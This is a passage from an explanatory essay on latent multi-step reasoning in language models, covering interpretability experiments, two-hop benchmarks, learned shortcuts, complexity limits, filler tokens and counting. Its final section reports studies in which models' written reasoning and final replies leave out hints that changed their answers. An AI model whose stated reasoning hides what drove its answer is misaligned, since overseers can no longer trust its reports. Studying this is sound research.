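So the answer depends on each group. Further tests support the roles in the table. For example, when the researchers swapped the positions of the two rules, the heads that locate the rule mattered most. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the letters are arbitrary and the same letter can be right in one puzzle and wrong in another.

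But "A" is a premise, so by the time the model writes that C is true, it has already written down the fact it needs. The experiment shows that a model trained on ordinary text can go from a question to a rule and from the rule to a fact within one pass, but it doesn't show that the model draws the conclusion in that pass.

The same work includes networks with only three layers, trained on the puzzles themselves. They were almost always right, but they mixed the stages together, and the second layer already contained part of the answer. A network therefore doesn't need separate stages to get these puzzles right.

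### Reading a reasoning tree from attention

A probe can cover more kinds of problem than a detailed circuit, but what it shows is weaker. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, built one that tries to reconstruct a reasoning tree, a diagram of which statements lead to which conclusion, from a model's attention patterns. They scored it against a network with random weights:

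score = (F − F(random)) / (1 − F(random))

F measures the probe's accuracy. A score of 0 means the probe does no better on these patterns than on those of the random network, and a score of 1 means it is perfectly accurate.

In one task, GPT-2 had to name the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. It couldn't do this after its ordinary training, so Hou and colleagues trained it further on the task, separately for each k from 1 to 8. Its accuracy then ranged from 91% to 99.6%. For k = 8, the probe scored 79% at identifying the eight smallest numbers and 94% at telling which of them was the answer, compared with 22% and 1% without the extra training. The probe could identify most of the small numbers from the early layers but could not pick out the answer well until layer 10, which suggests that the model narrows down the list before it chooses.

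To check whether the model uses these patterns, Hou and colleagues removed some of its heads. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the 10% of heads that respond most selectively to the size of a number, but hardly changed when they removed the 40% that respond most selectively to its position. This shows that the size-selective heads matter, but any way of finding the eighth smallest number must involve size. A stronger test would have been to replace the model's representation of the group of small numbers with that of another group and see whether the answer changed to match.

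Hou and colleagues also probed LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, on ProofWriter problems, which ask whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. The prompt included four solved examples. The probe again found the useful statements in the early layers and the order of the steps in the middle ones. However, when the number of statements in a problem rose from 4 to 24, the probe's score for finding the useful ones fell from 45% to 9%, while the model's accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. The probe may have missed useful statements because Hou and colleagues averaged or pooled the attention weights, or the model may have found the answers in some other way. They didn't remove any heads from LLaMA-7B, so for this model we have a correlation but no evidence that its answers depend on what the probe found.

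### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced one intermediate result with another in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model that had not been specially trained for the experiment. The model completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to say "Austin" after sentences of this kind.

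The researchers first built a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. The substitute let them draw a graph of how the features affect each other. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates another group, which makes the model name a capital. Together, the two groups raise the score of "Austin". But Dallas also connects to Austin directly, without going through Texas.

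The graph describes the substitute, which only approximates Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph against Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued with something that wasn't a capital, while the features for Texas stayed largely the same.

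For the most important test, they took the features for California from a prompt about the state containing Oakland. In the prompt about Dallas, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, even though the prompt still said "Dallas". This result meets the second condition, and it would be hard to explain if Claude had no separate step for finding a state's capital.

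Lindsey and colleagues say that the two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. This isn't surprising, since the two names must appear together in a great many texts. The swap shows that the path through Texas can determine the answer, but not how much that path contributed when nobody was interfering, or whether Claude would have said "Austin" without it.

The interventions were also forceful. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its usual value instead of switching it off. They also had to inject features more strongly when these represented places other than US states. They found the method satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. They describe the results as existence proofs, so the results don't show how often the model reasons this way.

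In a more recent Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues looked for intermediate concepts across many tasks. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It does this by measuring each activation's average effect across many contexts on the model's later output, according to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a blog post about the study.

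Once the concept of France is active in this form, Claude can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. This is evidence for a general procedure, because the same intermediate result can be used in different second steps. If Claude had only memorised pairs of questions and answers, it would not need a shared representation of France. When the researchers blocked these representations, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions. They also found that Claude doesn't use these representations to recall simple facts. So two equally short answers may come from different kinds of processing, depending on whether the model has to combine facts or just remember one.

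### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

The question about Dallas takes two steps, or hops, one from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. In an early study of two-hop questions, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of each hop in models trained on ordinary text. They found substantial evidence for the first hop but only moderate evidence for the second and for the two together. The results varied a lot between types of prompt. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

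Their later work, which includes the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics, excluded questions that the models might have answered by a shortcut. For the remaining questions, they measured how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing anything down. The best models did this about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. The intermediate answer also appeared more often in the models' activations for the types of question they did well on. It is therefore misleading to treat two-hop reasoning as a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

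A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues suggest that the order of the layers can explain this. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Particular layers help a model recall facts. If the model has identified Lennon only after most of the layers that could supply his spouse, it can't go back to them.

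They tested this with back-patching, which takes the model's state at a later layer, puts it into an earlier layer of a second run on the same prompt, and lets the model continue from there. This adds no outside information, but it lets the model apply the layers in between once more. Back-patching corrected many wrong answers. In the LLaMA models, it worked more often at the last position of the prompt than at the end of the phrase that describes Lennon, which may mean that the second hop fails more often than the first. For LLaMA 2 13B, the successful patches at the last position mostly came from late layers, as the explanation predicts.

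The experiment counts a question as solved if any of many pairs of layers works, so some of the successes may be luck. Even so, *Hopping Too Late* gives a good reason not to assume that every wrong one-word answer means the model couldn't make the inference. Sometimes the model seems able to do both steps but runs out of layers.

### Invented facts and newer models

Even a careful search of training texts may miss a sentence that links a question's subject directly to its answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* avoids this problem by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew.

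If a model learns that a fictional woman was born in Lyon and can then say which country she was born in, that is strong evidence that it combined the new fact with its knowledge that Lyon is in France, because no earlier text could have taught it to associate her name with France. Models' failure to combine two invented facts doesn't cancel out this evidence. Perhaps fine-tuning stores new facts in a way that makes them hard to use for a second inference step. Whatever the cause, the failure shows that models can't combine every pair of facts they have learned.

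Newer models do much better on questions about real facts. The question about Tesla comes from a test that includes many others like it, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer at once. Some of the results were these:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
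| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

A model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The test also avoids first hops that are too familiar. For example, "the 17th US president" is almost another name for Andrew Johnson, so a question about his birthday would be closer to one hop than two.

The figures for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without the filler, their two-hop scores were 17% and 46%. Gemini 3 Pro's figures are also somewhat uncertain because its written reasoning can't be turned off. The tester counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but the model may occasionally have produced reasoning that wasn't returned. With four hops, every model tested was at or near chance.

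Other questions from the same experiments suggest that the number of hops matters more than the number of facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right in all 128 attempts at adding the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. This takes two facts, but a model can recall them in parallel because neither depends on the other. The models did worse when they had to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76, so the answer is element 82, lead. The model has to finish the sum before it can look up the element. Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with the extra numbers and 20% without them.

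Recall seems to be part of the difficulty, since Claude Opus 4.5 could follow a longer chain when it only had to find each fact in the prompt. When the prompt contained tables with all the necessary facts, and repeated the tables and the question, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

These scores make the obvious shortcuts unlikely, but they are based only on the models' answers. The experiment with Texas and California looked inside a model, but used a question with an obvious shortcut. The case for latent reasoning about real facts therefore combines evidence from different questions and different models. It is a good case, and stronger than it was in 2024, but it would be stronger still if an experiment showed that changing 86 to 79 inside a model changes its answer from "radon" to "gold".

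### When a learned shortcut stops working

Arithmetic makes it easier to rule out recall, because experimenters can generate problems that no model has seen. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a network with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on problems such as "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", where it had to give c at once. The numbers wrap round after 22, so each answer is a single token.

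When every step used the result of the step just before it, the network learned to solve the problems almost perfectly. After training on problems with up to five steps, it correctly solved 99% of new problems with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven.

Lin and colleagues then ran a particularly clear test for intermediate results. In the problem above, d is 15. If the first two steps become "a=4+1, d=a+10", a is different but d is still 15. If they become "a=4+1, d=a+4", d is 9. They patched activations from each altered problem into the original one. From the end of the second step on, patches from the problem where d is still 15 had much less effect than patches from the one where d is 9. By that point, the network was mainly carrying forward the value of d rather than the numbers it had used to find it. Like the network that climbs trees, this one was trained on its task and represents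 and uses intermediate results.

The outcome was very different when they trained the network on the same problems with the steps in varying order. Its accuracy fell to about 40% on problems with five steps. What mattered most was whether a variable came after a minus sign, as in "b=13−a". These are the results, in percent, for problems with the steps in random order:

| Steps in the problem | No subtracted variable | One | Two | Three | Four |
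|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 73 | 26 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 23 | 8 | 8 | – |
| 5 | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

There are 23 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time. With five steps and two or more subtracted variables, the network did no better than that.

The likely reason is a shortcut. In "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", the answer is 9, and you can get it by adding the signed numbers, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, in any order, without working out a or b. If the second step is "b=13−a", then b is 5 and c is still 9, but adding the signed numbers gives 6 + 2 − 13 + 4 = −1. A quarter of the steps in the training problems had a subtracted variable, so the network had many examples from which to learn a better method.

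Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in four large models without special training on these problems. GPT-4o solved nearly all three-step problems with no subtracted variables but only about 30% of those with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, and the order of the steps made little difference. If it had worked through the steps one by one, the three-step problems should have been easier.

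They conclude that language models rely on shortcuts when they don't write out their reasoning. This is a plausible explanation of GPT-4o's mistakes, but they didn't look inside the model. Its accuracy of 30% is also far above chance, so it must sometimes have used a better method than adding up the signed numbers. Their own first network is a counterexample to their paper's title, if we take it as a claim about all transformers. The same architecture learned to compute step by step from one set of problems and learned a shortcut from another.

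### One answer for two different questions

A fixed preference for one kind of answer can also look like reasoning. In a 2026 test, several general-purpose models received small hierarchies of made-up concepts, similar to one where tigers are felines and felines are mammals. Each model had to find the best general explanation for facts about some members. In some problems the answer was one level up (one hop), like "feline", and in others it was two levels up (two hops), like "mammal". For most of the models, the accuracies on one-hop and two-hop problems added up to roughly 100%, as they would if a model favored one level regardless of the problem.

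A model that ignores the difference between the problems would produce this result. Suppose that it chooses the higher concept in a share p of all cases, whatever the problem. It is then right on a share p of the two-hop problems and on 1 − p of the one-hop problems, so

one-hop accuracy + two-hop accuracy = (1 − p) + p = 1

A model that solved every problem would get a total of 200%. If p is 0.9, the model scores 90% on the two-hop problems but only 10% on the easier ones, so the 90% doesn't by itself show skill at the harder task. A model that reached the higher concept through the lower one should be able to give the lower one when the problem calls for it, but DeepSeek V3 often gave the higher concept for both kinds of problem.

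The task in these problems was to find a good generalisation, and each problem had several technically possible answers, so a model that favours broad explanations isn't making a plain logical mistake. The result doesn't count against the deductions in the other experiments, but it is a reason to be cautious about two-hop scores without matching one-hop problems.

The same test also shows why finding information with a probe isn't enough to show that the model uses it. A probe could predict something about the answer as early as layer 8, but patching the early layers barely affected the model's output.

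## What a model can compute with extra words that it cannot compute without them

When models had to answer questions like the one about Tesla immediately, they did worse with each extra hop, and with four hops they were at or near chance. Critics of one-word answers are right that some problems need more sequential steps than one forward pass can perform. Written steps can make up the difference, and we can calculate how much they add from the network's architecture.

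### Counting the steps

A layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so the longest chain of dependent operations in a forward pass is on the order of L steps long, where L is the number of layers. A longer prompt doesn't lengthen this chain.

Written tokens lengthen the chain because the program feeds each one back in at the first layer. If a model writes T tokens before its answer, the answer can depend on T + 1 passes in succession:

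longest chain without written tokens ≈ L

longest chain with T written tokens ≈ L × (T + 1), which is on the order of L × T

A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens before answering can chain about 3,200 layer steps instead of 32. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the network's "effective depth".

Little information can get from the late layers of one pass to the early layers of the next. Later passes can look up the vectors that earlier passes computed, but a late layer's output is available only to the layers above it. A late result can return to the first layer only through the choice of the next token, which carries less than 17 bits of information when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If the model writes "64", the next pass can use that product from the first layer on, but a word like "well"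 probably carries back nothing useful.

### Following a list of swaps

Five cups stand in a row, with a coin under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps pairs of cups and then asks where the coin is.

| Positions swapped | Position of the coin afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 |

The answer is "4". If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, the coin ends up in position 2, so the order of the swaps matters. A model that writes down the right-hand column only has to apply one swap on each pass, to the position it has just written.

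A model that answers at once could apply one swap per layer, so with 32 layers it could handle about 32 swaps. It would be faster to combine the swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together move the cup in position 1 to position 3, the one in 2 to 1, and the one in 3 to 2, and we can work this out without knowing where the coin is. The network could combine the third and fourth swaps at the same time, then join the two results in the next layer. Each round roughly halves the list, so five swaps take three rounds and 1,000 swaps take ten. The order of the swaps still matters, but the network doesn't have to start with the first one. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a long enough list would need more rounds than the network has layers.

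Real models fall well short of this. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) used a similar task with four objects and found that a model answering immediately could lose track from three swaps onward, although it could still report the last swap correctly. The paper also compared 13 models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning increased the number of swaps the model could follow in 12 of them, and the median increase was a factor of 4.6.

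### The iteration head

Cabannes and colleagues, whose multiplication example appeared earlier, trained small two-layer transformers and looked inside them to see how the models use the steps they write. In the training tasks, as with the cups, each result depends on the previous result and the next item in a list.

Suppose each swap is a single token and the network has already written "2" and "3". To write the next position, it needs its latest result and the third swap. The latest result is the token it has just written, so it is already in the residual stream at that token. To find the third swap, the network must count the steps it has written. An attention head in the first layer attends to the marker that separates the list from the written steps, which lets the network compute this count. A head in the second layer uses the count to attend to the third swap. A feed-forward block then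 combines the swap with the latest result, and the network writes "1".

Cabannes and colleagues call this mechanism an iteration head. In principle, two layers are enough for a list of any length, because the network runs the same short procedure for each token. Each pass uses the result written by the previous one, so if someone changed the "3" to a "5" before the next pass, the network would apply the third swap to position 5.

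### Transformers with and without a chain of thought

Complexity theory makes the limit more precise by asking how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length n of the input. The results about transformers use four classes of problem, each of which includes the ones before it:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Its gates can take majority votes, and the number of gates may grow only as fast as some polynomial, such as n² or n³.
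- NC¹ contains the problems that a circuit of simple two-input gates can solve if its depth may grow with the logarithm of n. The problem of the five cups is among the hardest in this class.
- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of n.
- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial of n.

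Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. If the two were equal, a circuit of fixed depth could follow the cups through any number of swaps.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how what a transformer can compute depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering. The first row of the table is an earlier result that the paper builds on.

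| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can solve, but nothing that needs more memory than about n |
| A polynomial of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite automaton reads its input one item at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Five states are enough for the cups, one for each position of the coin. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer that has to answer at once can follow the coin through lists of every length, but a transformer can do so if it first writes about one token per swap.

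The proof that written tokens help shows how a transformer could simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step, so with t tokens it can do whatever the machine does in t steps. A few tokens help much less. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

These results concern idealised transformers whose internal numbers have a precision that grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. The positive results also assume that each head spreads its attention evenly over the positions it selects, that it can't draw on the current position, and that the network can normalise part of a vector separately. The limits on what transformers can do don't depend on these last three assumptions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known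 results for transformers without a chain of thought put them inside TC⁰.

Feng and colleagues proved similar results for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To keep the numbers simple, they used arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number. Under the same precision assumption, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, there is some length of problem that the network can't solve directly. But a network of constant size can write out a correct solution step by step, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. Feng and colleagues point out that the problems are difficult because so little of the work can run in parallel, not because of the total amount of work.

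They also trained transformers on these two problems and two others. Transformers that had to answer directly mostly got less than 60% right. Those trained on written solutions learned to solve the problems and also did well on somewhat longer ones.

### Long problems and short ones

All these limits concern what happens as problems get longer. Feng and colleagues prove that a network of a given depth must fail at some length, but they don't identify that length, and they note that a network of fixed depth can solve the problems if it is large enough. The theorems therefore don't rule out a model working out in a single pass where the football is, or the capital of the state containing Dallas, just as someone who can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head may still be able to work out 8 × 8 × 3 that way.

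On the process view, whether a model is reasoning depends on whether it applies a general procedure to the problems it can solve, and the theorems don't establish whether it does. A critic might object that a method that breaks down on long problems was never really reasoning, but that standard would rule out every physical reasoner, since even a person with a pencil eventually runs out of paper.

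The theorems are more useful to critics when a model immediately answers a very long problem correctly. If no network of fixed depth can solve the problem at every length, but the model keeps succeeding as the problem gets longer, it has probably found a shortcut that works on the test items. The network that learned to add signed numbers in any order had found such a shortcut.

The theorems also concern what a network could achieve with some setting of its weights (its internal numbers), not what training produces. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested trained models and found that, without a chain of thought, their accuracy fell to the baseline once the input became too large for their depth. Open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, also fell to the baseline without their chain. A chain of limited length helped them less as the input grew, which fits the idea that the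 number of steps has to grow with the problem.

### Do the words have to mean anything?

If written tokens help only by giving the network more computation, meaningless filler tokens might do as well.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between a question and its answer. They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question. One kind asks for a fact plus a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Another asks for the sum of two atomic numbers. The third asks for the last letter of a name, such as that of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The fourth gives equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79, which is 164. The accuracies without and with filler, in percent, were:

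| Question | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a number | 54 → 72 | – |
| The sum of two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| The last letter of a name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| A chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Filler dots, numbers and letters helped about equally, but numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less. Filler before the question didn't help. This makes sense because the model can't attend to later tokens, so nothing it computes at those filler tokens can depend on the question.

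To find out what the models did with the extra positions, Brauer and colleagues converted the vectors at those positions into words, as a model does after its last layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and their sum in the late layers just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

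They also used activation patching on 500 pairs of questions that required adding the same number to different facts. They copied the model's activations at the 100 dots after the first question to the dots after the second. The answer to the first question then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots therefore hold information that influences the answer, though in most cases the model could still draw on other sources.

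But filler can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps as a written result can. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. The extra positions let the network do more work in parallel, but the longest chain is still on the order of L, the number of layers. Brauer and colleagues' readings of the equation problems fit this. With dots, the intermediate results appeared in the same order of layers as in an ordinary single pass, but spread over more positions. With a chain of thought, each result appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

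Earlier attempts also suggest that filler suits parallel work. Brauer and colleagues recount that a 2023 study found no benefit from replacing the chain of thought with dots in commercial models. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after training on written solutions to the same task whose steps could run in parallel. For problems that need more depth, *Ceiling of a Task* shows that a chain produced by a shallow computation cannot raise accuracy above what is possible without a chain. Writing a row of dots takes no computation, so dots couldn't replace the written positions of the coin in a very long list of swaps.

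### Vectors in place of words

A network can also pass a vector forward instead of writing a word. The vector depends on what the network has just computed, so it can lengthen the chain of computation, and it can hold far more information than a single token.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a method of this kind called CODI. It trains a model both to write out the steps and to reach a similar internal state after producing a fixed number of vectors, here six. Their main network had three layers. Its task, taken from Cabannes and colleagues, was to multiply the previous result by the next number, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. From the numbers 3, 4 and 5, it should get 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which becomes 16.

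For problems with two multiplications, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result, 13 in the example, at all six vectors. When they replaced the activations at the start of the sequence with those from a problem with a different intermediate result, the answer usually changed. The last number reached the answer position by another, more or less direct route. With three multiplications, the network formed both intermediate results. With four or more, Liang and Pan reliably found only the last one or two, even when six vectors could have held them all.

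The reason seems to be that the task lets the network discard information. If the next number is 10, the results 3, 8 and 13 all lead to 31, so the network doesn't need to distinguish them. When the numbers wrapped round at a prime instead of 50, different results hardly ever led to the same number, because multiplying by anything except 0 keeps them distinct. The network's accuracy then fell, and the intermediate results became faint or disappeared. So a network with extra passes through its layers won't necessarily use them to go through every step.

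Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, used words and vectors together. Their model reads a problem a few tokens at a time. After each group, a small added component can write a thought in words, and another turns the thought into vectors, which the model adds to the next group of tokens near the first layer. The thoughts never become part of the text that the model reads. Amos and colleagues compared this method with four others, using small models from the Qwen2.5 family. One of these, Coconut, passes vectors forward without putting anything into words. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

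| Method | School maths problems | Two-hop questions | Tracking variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 34.1 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Chain of thought | 60.5 | 54.8 | 87.8 |
| Coconut | 32.7 | 33.7 | – |
| Thinking States | 42.2 | 54.9 | 97.7 |

For the last column, the models learned from problems with up to 40 changes to the variables and were tested on problems with 40 to 100. Thinking States did better than chain of thought on this test, about as well on the two-hop questions, and much worse on the maths problems. Coconut did no better than answering directly on the first two tests.

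So the steps don't have to be readable, or even be words. They give the network more depth only if what returns to the first layer depends on the result so far. A model that returns something other than words could follow a long list of changes and then reply with a single word. Words have a practical advantage because people can use them to show a model which intermediate results to produce, and Amos and colleagues still relied on written steps to train their model.

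### Counting identical items

In their main experiment, Dai and Fan gave models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They told the models to return "only one integer with no words, punctuation, or explanation". This ruled out written steps in the reply, but models with a reasoning mode could still write a chain of thought before it. A model's total output, including any chain of thought, was limited to 8,192 tokens.

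The first version of the paper, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, came out in May 2026. It covered 126 model variants and called the measure Stable Counting Capacity. The later version covers 205 models and defines the capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on. Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, reached 317. Accuracy usually stayed high up to the limit and then fell sharply.

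Dai and Fan measured 77 models with and without reasoning. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens when it reasoned. Some models reached the token limit before they lost count, but quadrupling the limit raised the median change only from zero to one item.

The depth limit isn't what stops the models here, so their failure doesn't contradict the claim that written steps help. Counting is easy to do in parallel, and the majority gates of TC⁰ are well suited to it. Dai and Fan note that no theoretical result predicts or forbids success at any particular length. Written steps may fail to help because they don't tell the model where it is in the row. After writing "37", it has to find the 38th "a", which is identical to its neighbours. Claude Sonnet 5 lost count at 89 items, but it could follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word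 pointed to another, because it could look up every word by name.

The May version argued from these limits that models count by using up a finite supply of internal states, like someone counting on fingers, and then guess, rather than stably applying a rule. A limit alone is weak evidence for this, since people also lose count in their heads. The effect of changing the symbols is better evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did, and a fully general procedure shouldn't depend on the separator. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the row, however, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and the way of writing the row accounted for only 6%. The later version proposes, as a hypothesis, that counting may measure a distinct capacity.

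Below the limit, there is evidence that the single integer can come from a running count. Dai and Fan copied the internal states at the last 8 to 12 items of one row into the same places in a row of a different length, then let the row continue. If the model keeps a count in those states, it should continue from the first row's count. With gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the answer was exactly the number this predicts in 10 of 13 cases. With two other models, it was in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18.

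## Whether written reasoning is better evidence than a one-word answer

Dai and Fan had to look inside models for signs of a running count, because an integer alone doesn't show how a model reached it. A critic of one-word answers may suggest the easier method of having the model write out its steps. Those steps may not show how the model found its answer, even if the extra tokens can help it find the right one.

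### What a reader gains from the steps

Steps make a lucky guess less likely. If a story mentions six places and a model picks one at random, it names the right one 1/6 of the time, or about 17%. Now suppose that the model has to give a four-step path through a grid, that it can go up, down, left or right at each step, and that only one path is correct. The chance of guessing it is

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/256 ≈ 0.4%

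Imagine a tester who at first thinks it equally likely that a model can solve the problem and that it is guessing. If a model that can solve the problem always gets it right, then after one right answer

probability that it can solve the problem = 1 / (1 + chance of a lucky guess)

This is 86% after the right place and 99.6% after the right path.

The path is better evidence than the single word because it contains four choices and is therefore harder to guess, though it explains no more. Four one-word questions with six possible places each would be even harder, since a guesser would get them all right only once in 1,296 attempts on average. If walls leave only two directions open at each step, the chance of guessing the path rises to 1/16.

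The calculation also doesn't account for shortcuts. A model that always names the last place mentioned isn't guessing at random, and it may answer many questions of the same kind correctly. Requiring the model to write who is holding the football and where that person went can help, because the written steps may show that it missed one of these facts.

Written steps also show where a solution goes wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answered directly gave 27, which doesn't reveal the mistake. With a chain of thought, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and a reader can check each step.

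Wei and colleagues read 100 such solutions to school maths problems by the model LaMDA. Of the 50 with the right answer, 48 had sound steps and two were right by coincidence. Of the 50 with the wrong answer, 23 were almost correct, with a slip in arithmetic, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step, and 27 had serious errors of understanding or coherence. Someone who graded only the final answers would have given the two coincidental answers full credit and treated all 50 wrong ones alike.

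In another test, the model wrote its steps after the answer and did about as well as with no steps at all. So the benefit of writing the steps first doesn't come merely from prompting the model with worked solutions.

Even so, Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is really reasoning. They chose the name "chain of thought" because the text mimics a step-by-step thought process. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) explains how a model could produce such text without much reasoning. Worked examples in a prompt make the model more likely to continue in the same style, and the paper advises caution about calling the result reasoning. Researchers check whether the steps are more than style by testing whether they are faithful, meaning that they correctly report what determined the answer.

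### When the text leaves out what changed the answer

One way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint that changes the answer and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models followed biased prompts without mentioning the bias in their chains of thought.

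Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with hints towards a particular wrong option. The hints included a statement that a Stanford professor believed in this option and a statement that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the model switched to the hinted option. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged reliance on the hint.

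It did so in 69.7% of the cases, so about three chains of thought in ten left out something that appears to have changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and had no clear relation to their size. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
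| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These figures depend heavily on how one defines an acknowledgement. Young's second method searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and for the expert's opinion it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Much of the difference probably arises because a model can mention the professor and then present its choice as the result of an independent argument. The rate also varies between studies. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) had reported 39% with less explicit hints.

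Which text one reads also matters. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, though a reply may also omit the hint because it is short. Either way, someone who reads only the reply would not learn about the hint. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out that some commercial models show users only a summary of the intermediate text.

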